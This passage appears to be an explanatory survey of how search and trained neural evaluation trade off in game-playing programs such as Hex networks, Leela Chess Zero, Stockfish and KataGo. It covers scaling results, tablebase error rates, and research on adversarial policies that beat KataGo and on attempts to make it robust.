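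All these ratings came from programs that searched 64 nodes per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 node to 512, using networks trained on the 9×9 board. With each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search computation. This continued down to a single node, where the program simply plays the network's choice, so in this game a better network could replace search completely.

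The exchange rate surprised Jones, who had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation during a game than during training. Jones expected this because a search has to improve the choice of move in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that may arise. But the computation used in training can be spread over every move the program will ever make, while a search helps with only one.

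### The cheapest split

Jones's exchange rate can be used to work out how much a program should spend on training if it will make N moves in its lifetime. This calculation is arithmetic from the fit and does not appear in Jones's paper. Let T be the computation spent on training and S the computation spent on searching for each move. At a fixed playing strength, S falls by a factor of 15 whenever T rises by a factor of 10. Since log₁₀(15) is about 1.18,

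S = k·T^(−1.18),

where k depends on the strength required. The total cost is

T + N·S = T + N·k·T^(−1.18).

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives

1 − 1.18·N·k·T^(−2.18) = 0.

Multiplying by T and rearranging gives T = 1.18·N·k·T^(−1.18), or

T = 1.18·N·S.

Training should therefore use about 1.18 times as much computing power as all later search, or 54 per cent of the total. If the program will make a hundred times as many moves, it should get about 8.3 times as much training and about a twelfth as much search per move.

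In the following table, the three programs are invented, but they follow Jones's exchange rate and would all play equally well:

| Training | Search per move | Total for 10⁶ moves | Total for 10⁸ moves | Total for 10¹⁰ moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁸ | **2.5 × 10¹⁴** | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ | 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | **2.0 × 10¹⁵** | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁵ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | **1.7 × 10¹⁶** |

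The program with the least training is cheapest for a million moves, and the one with the most is cheapest for ten billion.

The rule applies only within the range Jones measured, which was one game on one board size with searches of up to 512 nodes. It stops working when the search reaches a single node, because more training can't shrink the search further. It also gives computation during training the same weight as computation during play. A tournament clock limits only the time spent playing, so developers have a reason to train a program for much longer than the rule suggests.

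### Other board games

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) looked for similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid. In Pentago, they try to make a line of five and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes with the AlphaZero method, repeating each training run six times, and rated 1,326 AI players in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

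They wrote the expected score of player i against player j as

1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α),

where C is the training computation of each player, assuming the best network size for that amount. An exponent of α corresponds to a gain of 400·α Elo points for each tenfold increase. A similar formula describes the effect of network size when every network has as much training as it can use.

| Game | Gain from ten times the training computation | Gain from a network ten times as large |
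|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 500 | Not measured separately |
| Connect Four | 220 | 352 |
| Pentago | 220 | 348 |

Connect Four and Pentago have almost identical slopes, although a player has up to 288 options per turn in Pentago and at most seven in Connect Four. The slope for Hex is more than twice as steep. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games themselves or from the networks, since they changed only the width of their networks while Jones also changed the depth. All three games seem to follow a straight line, but its slope would have to be measured again for chess or Go.

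In Connect Four, players using the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. They still used 300 search steps per move, so the result does not show that the networks could play as well without search.

### Chess without search

No perfect reference exists for full chess, so researchers have trained models on Stockfish's evaluations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

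They used this data to train *transformers*, the kind of neural network behind large language models, in which each part of the input can draw on information from every other part. Given a position and a move, the network predicts the chance of winning after the move. To play, the program picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance. A program with a perfect evaluation would choose its moves the same way, but this network's evaluation is imperfect.

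The largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Stockfish reached 2713 using the same 50 milliseconds per legal move as when it was the network's teacher. The gap of 414 points means the network should score about 8 per cent against Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference between the network's two ratings. People often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do. The researchers did not test which reason matters most.

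The network had particular trouble finishing games it was winning easily. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value of 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or ten, so the program sometimes switched from one winning plan to another and made no progress. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had the program play Stockfish's preferred move whenever the network valued its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The program's ratings therefore include a little help from Stockfish's search.

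Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. The tournament rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether still larger networks would catch up with Stockfish.

### Leela's networks

A different design helped more than the last doubling in size. Ruoss's transformer reads the board as a line of text, which puts two opposite corners at opposite ends, even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network one input for each square and let it learn how each pair of squares was related. They trained it on 500 million games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself.

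Two years later, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) let these relations depend on the position. For example, one part of the network connects squares by many kinds of piece movement early in the game, but mostly by king moves in the endgame.

Both papers measured playing strength without tree search and used Ruoss's rating of 2299 as the reference point. A program can choose a move by policy, which takes one evaluation, or by value, which takes one evaluation per legal move.

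| Network | Choice by | Operations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 2024 | Value | 427 billion | 2299 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 2024 | Policy | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| Monroe and Chalmers, 2024 | Value | 256 billion | 2385 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 2026 | Policy | 7.6 billion | 2374 |
| Monroe and colleagues, 2026 | Value | 152 billion | 2466 |

Leela's 2026 network uses less than a fiftieth as much computation per move as Ruoss's largest network, yet its rating is slightly higher when it chooses moves by policy. The training data may account for some of the difference, because Ruoss's network learned from Stockfish's scores and Leela's learned from games played with tree search.

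Leela also gained from the new network when it used its normal search, playing over 100 Elo points better than with an older network of about the same size. Without search, the gap was 278 points by policy and 298 by value. Search evidently corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes, although draws between very strong programs also tend to shrink rating differences.

### Training a network to play without search

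These Leela networks were designed to guide a search, not to play alone. Their policy was trained to predict how a Monte Carlo tree search would divide its visits among the moves, which is useful for guiding another search but may not be the best way to choose a single move. The networks were also trained on positions from games played with search. They play worse without search, so they reach different kinds of positions.

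Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tried to correct both problems. They took a released Leela network, had it play against itself without search, and adjusted it towards moves that improved its expected result. They also penalised it for dropping moves the original network had rated as promising. Without any such restraint, the network soon settled on a single opening line.

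After about 2,000 training steps, Miłosz and colleagues' best version gained 16.6 Elo points, give or take 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321, a score of 52 per cent. A closely related version solved 94.9 per cent of 100,000 chess puzzles, compared with 93.9 per cent for the original. The improvement in playing strength is small, and they caution that choosing the best of many versions probably exaggerates it.

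For comparison, they trained another copy directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 per cent of the test puzzles but lost 258 Elo points. A puzzle always contains a winning idea, whereas most positions in a game do not, so practice on puzzles alone may have taught the network to look for combinations that weren't there. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss more generally to the difference between the training positions and those the network reaches in its own games. Neumann and Gros similarly found, in the smaller games they studied, that a network's errors on positions labelled by a solver were a poor guide to its playing strength.

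Self-play without search also had a limit. It mostly promoted moves that the original network had ranked second or third. The original network had given the correct move a probability below 5 per cent in 390 of the positions it got wrong, and the best versions did not learn to find the move in any of them. A network learns from the moves it tries, and it rarely tries a move to which it gives a very low probability. A tree search can find such a move by exploring the positions that follow it, and the network can then learn from the search.

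### Do these networks look ahead?

A program that makes one pass through a network performs no explicit search, but the network's calculation might still involve future moves. Leela's networks are convenient for testing this because they keep a separate set of numbers for each square. The network that researchers have studied most has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

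The main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. Jenner's group chose puzzles that the network solved and that were hard to solve without considering future moves. They tested each one as follows:

1. Change the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the network no longer favours the solution.
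2. Run the network on the changed position and store the numbers it produces for each square.
3. Run it again on the original position, but replace the numbers for one square with the stored ones.
4. Measure how much less likely the network is to choose the correct first move.

Suppose the solution is a move by White, a reply by Black and another move by White. Replacing the numbers for the square where White's second move would end had an unusually large effect, even though nothing had moved there yet. The researchers also found a single connection that carried information from that square to the square where White's first move would end. Removing this connection often made the first move much less likely. A simple statistical model could predict White's second move from the network's internal numbers in up to 90 per cent of the solved puzzles.

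These tests are good evidence that the network takes at least one future move of its own into account. The researchers chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely to matter, so the tests do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also traces a Leela network's calculations and concludes that the network works in parallel, rather than going through lines of play one at a time as a tree search does.

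Looking ahead does not guarantee that the network will play the move it finds. Sandmann and colleagues read off the network's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker.

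The solution to 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favoured safe play, which is sensible in most positions. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had missed but failed on 129 that the original had solved.

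Internal look-ahead moves some of the search into the evaluation, but a network has a fixed number of layers and does the same amount of work in an easy position as in a hard one. Miłosz and colleagues measured how well the released Leela network found forced checkmates of different lengths:

| Length of the forced checkmate | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% |
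| 3 moves | 92.6% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% |

The network has to play every move correctly to solve one of these positions, so some decline is inevitable as the checkmates get longer. But the network also gets worse at finding the first move. The correct first move in a five-move checkmate leaves a four-move checkmate. If the network solves 77.2 per cent of those, it finds the first move of a five-move checkmate only about 75 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, it finds the first move of a three-move checkmate about 94 per cent of the time. These estimates assume that the remaining positions are about as difficult as the ones in the separate tests.

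### What search still adds

Ruoss and colleagues also rated two other networks with and without search:

| Network | By policy | By value | With 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The search added 693 points to AlphaZero's network and 566 to Leela's, compared with choosing moves by policy. Leela's better network gained less, but a lead of 566 points still means an expected score of about 96 per cent.

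A tree search also gains much more strength from its evaluations than a program that only evaluates every legal move. Leela gained 126 points, or less than 30 per doubling, when it went from one evaluation to the 20 to 30 needed to evaluate each legal move and pick the best. It gained another 440, or more than 100 per doubling, when it went from there to 400 search steps. The tree search can ignore most of the bad moves and follow the good ones several plies deep.

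A better network can nevertheless replace an older program's search. The 2026 Leela network is rated 2466 when it chooses moves by value, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 search steps. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that one AlphaZero evaluation takes 1.77 billion operations, so 400 take about 700 billion. The newer network needs only 152 billion to choose a move. The two ratings come from separate tournaments and have margins of error of up to 36 points, but the comparison suggests that better evaluation has cut the computation needed during a game to about a fifth. The newer network has about seven times as many parameters, and much of the reduction depends on training before the game.

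A program with the better network can still add search to it. Sandmann's forgotten puzzles help explain why adding search works so well. In 97 per cent of them, the network's value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose, so a program would often find its mistake by looking one ply ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that Leela uses in training, the most visited move was correct in 99.4 per cent of these puzzles.

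The final layer of the network gave the correct move a low probability in the forgotten puzzles, so this search took longer to explore it. The same layer made the search faster in the puzzles that the network had already solved, which suggests that a policy can save time in most positions and still waste it in exceptional ones.

### Why small and large networks can both succeed

Stockfish and Leela combine evaluation and search in different proportions. Stockfish uses NNUE, a small network that updates its calculation after each move, and searches a huge number of positions. One evaluation by the 2026 Leela network takes 7.6 billion operations. If a small network needed 100,000 operations per evaluation, it could evaluate 76,000 positions with the same arithmetic. The difference in time is smaller because large networks run on graphics processors, which are faster.

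In a simple model, a larger network improves play when its better evaluation adds more to the program's rating than the slower search takes away. Suppose that making a network ten times as large adds *a* Elo points if the number of positions searched stays the same, and that searching ten times as many positions adds *b* points. If the larger network takes ten times as long per position, a program with a fixed computing budget can search only a tenth as many positions, so its rating changes by *a* − *b*. If *a* is 300 and *b* is 200, the rating rises by 100 points. If *a* is only 100 for the next tenfold increase in size and *b* is still 200, the rating falls by 100. The best size is where the two gains are equal, and somewhat larger or smaller networks give nearly the same rating.

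Neumann and Gros found that the best network size for Connect Four depended on the computing budget. They gave every player the same amount of computation per move, so the smallest networks could run up to a hundred times as many search steps as the largest. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the trend broke because the large networks had too little computation left for search. With a bigger budget, the trend continued to larger sizes, so a small network that was best at one budget could lose to a larger network at another.

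Stockfish and Leela also search differently, and each method suits its network. Stockfish's alpha-beta search examines so many positions that it can correct many of the small network's errors by following the moves that expose them. Leela's Monte Carlo tree search examines far fewer positions, so it needs a network that can rule out most moves immediately and judge the remaining positions well.

The two programs therefore tend to make different mistakes. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a position that should have been lost, set up a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as seven pawns better. Its estimate stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Monroe and Chalmers's network, without any search, gave a 76 per cent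 chance of a draw and put 93 per cent of its probability on the only move that preserved the draw. Searching deeper did not help Stockfish much because the position looked just as good for it many moves later. In a short forced checkmate, however, a few more plies of search can correct a large network's error.

In competitions, neither approach has won consistently. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela with the new networks beat Stockfish in the final of the eleventh Top Chess Engine Championship cup, a knockout event, and won two other events in the series that used a different format. They still describe Stockfish as the perennial champion and generally the strongest program. These events use powerful modern hardware, which suits a large network. Hippke's simulations of older computers suggest that Leela would do worse on slow machines.

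## How far from perfect play are the strongest programs?

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports ratings for two networks for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. On the KataGo project's own scale, a large network is rated about 13,489 and a much smaller one about 7,098. The large network should therefore win essentially every game between them, but the ratings don't measure how often it chooses a wrong move. To measure that, researchers need positions with a proven result, or opponents that can expose the mistakes.

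### What self-play can prove

A program's games against itself can prove that it is imperfect, even if nobody knows how the game would end with perfect play. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that both colours win games when programs like AlphaZero play themselves. If White can force a win from the start, Black can win only after a mistake by White, and if White can't, White can win only after a mistake by Black.

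The same reasoning gives a minimum number of games that contain a mistake. Suppose a program plays 100 games against itself, of which White wins 20, Black wins 10 and 70 are draws. If perfect play leads to a draw, at least 30 games contain a mistake. If it leads to a win for White, at least 80 do, and if it leads to a win for Black, at least 90 do. So at least 30 games contain a mistake, whatever the result of perfect play. The real number may be much higher, because two mistakes in one game can cancel out.

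### Leela against the chess tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela Chess Zero with tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with few pieces. They used all legal positions in nine endings with three or four pieces, counting mirror images once. They left out positions where every move leads to the same result, including all lost positions, because no move there can be a mistake. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

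They tested two networks from the same training run, a weak one rated 1717 and a strong one rated 3062. These are the combined results for the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million test positions:

| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Search cut the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 12 and the strong network's by a factor of 67. Training therefore improved both the first choice of move and how well search corrected it.

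Haque (2021), a thesis on the same experiments, adds a harder ending with five pieces, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Haque took a random 1 per cent of its positions, which left 830,716 after the same exclusions. The strong network made these errors:

| Search steps | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034% | 0.086% |
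| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With 1,600 steps, Leela still chose a wrong move in about one five-piece position out of 3,600. Without search, its error rate was about eight times as high with five pieces as with four, and with 1,600 steps it was about 70 times as high. But Haque picked the five-piece ending partly because it contains difficult positions, so the number of pieces may not be the only cause. These rates also do not describe ordinary games, because the test gives every position equal weight, including many with an obvious winning capture that strong players would rarely allow.

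A short search fixes mistakes more reliably when checkmate is near. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, a search of 400 steps removed every mistake in won positions less than 35 plies from checkmate, but some mistakes remained at greater distances. Without search, the network made mistakes even close to checkmate, especially at distances that few positions share. It may have seen too few of those positions in training, but Haque had not counted how often they appeared in the training data.

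Stockfish also makes mistakes in such endings. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested Stockfish and Leela without search on endings with three to five pieces. Stockfish chose wrongly in 1.47 per cent of won positions and 1.67 per cent of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32 and 1.07 per cent. A 400-node search greatly reduced both programs' mistakes and narrowed the gap between them. But Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a rating of 2850, hundreds of points below Stockfish's full strength, so we can learn little from the comparison about Stockfish at its best.

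### When a longer search makes the move worse

Leela's search occasionally replaced a correct move with a mistake. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4, which the network ranked narrowly first. With up to 1,600 search steps, Leela moved the king to b3 instead, which only draws. In the winning line, both pawns become queens, and White then wins Black's queen with a check. The network rated the positions before that check as nearly drawn, so the search rated the pawn move as unpromising until it reached the check after about 2,200 steps. Leela chose the winning move from 2,700 steps on.

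The search took much longer to correct its error in a position from the five-piece ending. The network's first choice was a winning move, and so was the search's choice for the first 36 steps. From then until step 80,187, the search chose moves that only draw. Haque treats this as a local case of lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to a worse decision. As visits accumulate, the average of the network's evaluations outweighs its initial preference for a move, so repeated errors in those evaluations can lead the search to a worse move.

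A long winning line doesn't always cause this problem. The longest win in the same ending takes 131 plies, yet Leela chose a correct first move immediately and kept it as the search grew.

### KataGo against an exact Go solver

Nobody can build similar tablebases for Go, because the board fills up as the game goes on, whereas chess endings become simpler as pieces leave the board. But late in a Go game, safe stones often divide the areas still being contested from one another. A solver can analyse each area separately and then use combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games made up of independent parts, to find the best move on the whole board. It calculates how much a move in each area would gain and plays the move whose gain is at least as good as all the others. If there is no such move, it runs a minimax search on the leading candidates.

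Husna and Müller used such a solver to check KataGo's choices. They began with 22 problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe in which White can win by half a point, and redrew them to make the separate areas clear to the solver. They created more positions by having the solver play perfect games and by removing parts of one problem. The table shows how often KataGo found a correct move, averaged over five runs:

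| Test positions | Number | Small network, no search | Large network, no search | Large network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Redrawn problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| From perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one problem | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves, while the original problems have only one or two. The researchers increased the search to 102,400 visits, but the large network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo did not find the only winning move even with more than 200,000 visits. It put White's chance of winning below 40 per cent after every move, although the winning move guarantees a win. In another problem, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched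 to a losing one in longer searches.

Husna and Müller explain that the network has not learned the exact values of moves in long, narrow corridors between the two sides' stones, and often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less. Such an error rarely matters in a game with a large winning margin, but here every fraction of a point counts. KataGo also lost whole games this way. Playing the winning side against the solver from 120 positions in the perfect games, it won 109 with 500 visits per move. According to the talk by Haque and colleagues, the solver won all 120 from the winning side.

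### Nim: perfect play from a short formula

Nim is also made up of independent parts, but its solution is much simpler. A computer using the binary rule described earlier can find a perfect move almost instantly, even with very large piles. Yet Bei Zhou and Søren Riis found that AlphaZero-style learning struggled with Nim on larger boards.

An approximate evaluation is of little use in Nim. Suppose each pile has between zero and seven matches. Whatever the other piles contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes for the last pile makes the position lost for the player to move. A network that evaluated every position as won would be right seven times out of eight, but it could never identify a winning move, because a winning move has to leave the opponent in a lost position. For example, the player to move is lost with piles of 3, 5 and 6, but taking one match from any pile produces a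 won position that looks almost the same.

Approximate judgements usually work well in chess and Go, because a player who is far ahead often stays ahead after a small change to the board. In Nim, however, the result depends on every pile at once. Perfect play can therefore be hard for a general learning method to discover even when it takes little computation.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

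Random endgame positions may miss a program's worst mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) looked for them by training another program, an adversary, to beat fixed versions of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in these games. During its search, it could run KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it could not see the network's weights. It trained first against an early version of KataGo, then against stronger versions, and then against KataGo with more search.

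The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often did not detect the danger until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is well above human strength, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games against it. By the Elo formula, that win rate would put the adversary 623 points above KataGo, but amateurs can beat the adversary, so no single rating for each player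 can account for these results.

People can also learn the trick. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the program nine handicap stones.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the adversary. The adversary won 82 per cent of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72 per cent when it used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Each match had only 50 games, so the difference between the two win rates may be chance. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five games with positions in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

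### Attempts to make Go programs robust

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding positions with these rings to its training, at first in 0.08 per cent of its games against itself. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

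Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's main developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method for determining whether a group is safe, which might fail on large rings.

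| Program under attack | Its visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

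The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the research group's website. The researchers used a different adversary for each version of KataGo, so the table doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat between December 2023 and May 2024. All the adversaries in the table win by capturing rings, though the rings differ in size and in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's networks evidently have to learn many of them separately.

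The nine rounds made KataGo harder to exploit. Its final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries when it used at least a short search. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that version. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The adversary from the last round, which had taken 26 per cent as much computation as KataGo, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

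Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but did worse as KataGo searched more.

These experiments show that defending against one known adversary is fairly easy, but none of the three defences stopped a newly trained one. The newest network tested dates from May 2024. Later networks may resist these adversaries, but a fair test would require training new adversaries against those networks.

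### Plaskett's puzzle

Some chess positions also mislead strong programs. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) compared Stockfish 14 and Leela on a famous problem composed by Gijs van Breukelen. The grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White can force checkmate in 15 moves, but the solution involves giving up pieces while already behind in material. The researchers used a corrected version, because Black could escape checkmate in the original.

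Stockfish searched nearly 1.9 billion positions in about 24 minutes before it found the solution. The checkmate is about 30 plies deep, but Stockfish had to reach a nominal depth of 37. Maharaj and colleagues attribute this to late-move reductions, a technique Stockfish uses to search unpromising moves less deeply. White's third move, a bishop check that sacrifices a knight, probably came near the end of Stockfish's move list, because other moves left White with more material.

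Leela did not find the solution after searching 60 million positions. Its network gave the correct first move, a knight check, a probability of 7.4 per cent, and Leela spent 92.5 per cent of its search on a different knight move. After the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the checkmate in 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point.

Leela examined far fewer positions, but each one takes much more computation. Maharaj and colleagues based a fair comparison on the hardware in a computer chess championship, where Stockfish can search about 1,084 positions for each one that Leela searches. By that measure, Leela had 34 times as much computation as Stockfish and still failed to solve the whole puzzle. Even with the first move provided, it used about 12 times as much. One puzzle can't establish which program is better at finding such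 moves in general, but it shows how a network that strongly favors the wrong moves can keep a search away from the right line.

### Which mistakes do search and evaluation remove?

More search removes mistakes when it reaches positions that the program evaluates correctly. Leela needed only a few thousand steps in the pawn race because its network evaluated the position as winning once the search reached the check on Black's queen. Stockfish corrected its assessment of Plaskett's puzzle when its search reached the checkmate, which needs no evaluation.

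Better evaluation removes mistakes that would otherwise take an enormous search to correct. On the original and redrawn Go problems, KataGo's small network with 102,400 visits found a correct move about 60 per cent of the time. The large network did about as well with no search. Training also removed more than 97 per cent of the mistakes Leela made without search in four-piece endings.

In the Go problem that KataGo failed to solve, and in the attacks on KataGo, the network misjudged whole families of related positions, so searching longer mostly added more wrong evaluations. Exact methods could solve the problem because they divide the board into independent areas, which KataGo's network hadn't learned to value precisely. An exhaustive search would remove all these errors, but searches of up to a billion visits left some of them.

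### Do frequent draws show near-perfect play?

The best chess programs often draw with one another. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw. If so, perfect players would draw every game from it, so frequent draws are consistent with nearly perfect play. But the programs still make some mistakes. Stockfish's developers test it in pairs of games, in which the two programs play the same opening twice and swap colors. Perfect players would always tie a pair, even if the opening gave White a winning position, because each would win once. Some pairs between Stockfish 19 and Stockfish 18 were not tied, so each of those contains at least one mistake.

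Two programs can draw a game despite making mistakes if neither exploits the other's. If each makes an average of 0.01 result-changing mistakes per game and they always exploit each other's, about 2 per cent of their games will be decisive. The share is about the same if they make ten times as many mistakes but exploit only a tenth of them. Closely related programs are especially likely to miss the same winning moves. In the five-piece ending described earlier, two copies of Leela with 1,600 search steps per move might well draw a position that White can win.

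A high draw rate against ordinary opponents is also weak evidence that a program can withstand an opponent trained to exploit a weakness. KataGo was stronger than any human player for years before anyone published the attack on its rings of stones. Wang and colleagues did not test chess programs, so their results do not show whether Stockfish has a comparable weakness.

A program's evaluations may also become stable as it searches more, but stable evaluations can be wrong. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post, describes a large expansion of KataGo's analysis of openings on a 9×9 board. Most of the lines rated as draws in the earlier books kept that rating, while the evaluations of some less favoured variations changed a great deal. The stable lines may well be true draws. But KataGo's estimate of White's chances also stayed fairly steady, at 30 to 34 per cent, in the Go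 problem it never solved, where White had a certain win.

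## Do budget-dependent methods cause sudden jumps in capability?

If the best method changes as computing budgets grow, programs might improve suddenly when programmers switch to a new one. This depends on when people find the new method and how quickly they raise their budgets. The hypothetical methods A and B from the discussion of crossovers can produce either smooth improvement or a sharp jump.

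### When a crossover produces a jump

Suppose programmers have always known both methods and have tested them at many budgets. They switch from A to B at the crossover, 10⁶ nodes per move, so the best rating starts rising faster there but doesn't jump. Jones's smooth curves for Hex look like many such switches in a row, because each point comes from whichever network was best at that budget.

Programmers can sometimes predict a crossover before they have the computing power to reach it. At 10⁴ nodes, B is 200 points weaker than A. But between 10³ and 10⁴ nodes, B gains 300 points and A gains 200. If both keep gaining at those rates, they will be equally strong at 10⁶ nodes. A programmer who tests each method at only one small budget won't see that B is improving faster, and so has no reason to keep it.

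The record does jump if nobody thinks of B until budgets have passed the crossover:

| Budget when somebody discovers B | Method A | Method B | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 2200 | 2200 | 0 |
| 10⁸ | 2600 | 2800 | 200 |
| 10¹⁰ | 3000 | 3400 | 400 |

We can judge whether 200 points is a lot by comparing it with the progress people were already making. Suppose faster hardware is the only source of progress and the budget grows by the same factor every year. Each tenfold increase adds 200 points to A's rating and 100 points to B's lead. If people discover B t years after the crossover, the jump equals t/2 years of earlier progress. For the jump to equal ten years of progress, they would have to overlook B for twenty years after the crossover. If B gained 600 points per tenfold increase instead of 300, five years would be enough.

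A project can also cause a jump without a new idea, by using far more computing power than anyone else. If everyone uses B at 10⁸ nodes and one project increases its search to 10¹¹, its rating rises from 2800 to 3700. Real gains are often smaller. AlphaGo gained only 278 points when DeepMind increased the number of GPUs from 8 to 280.

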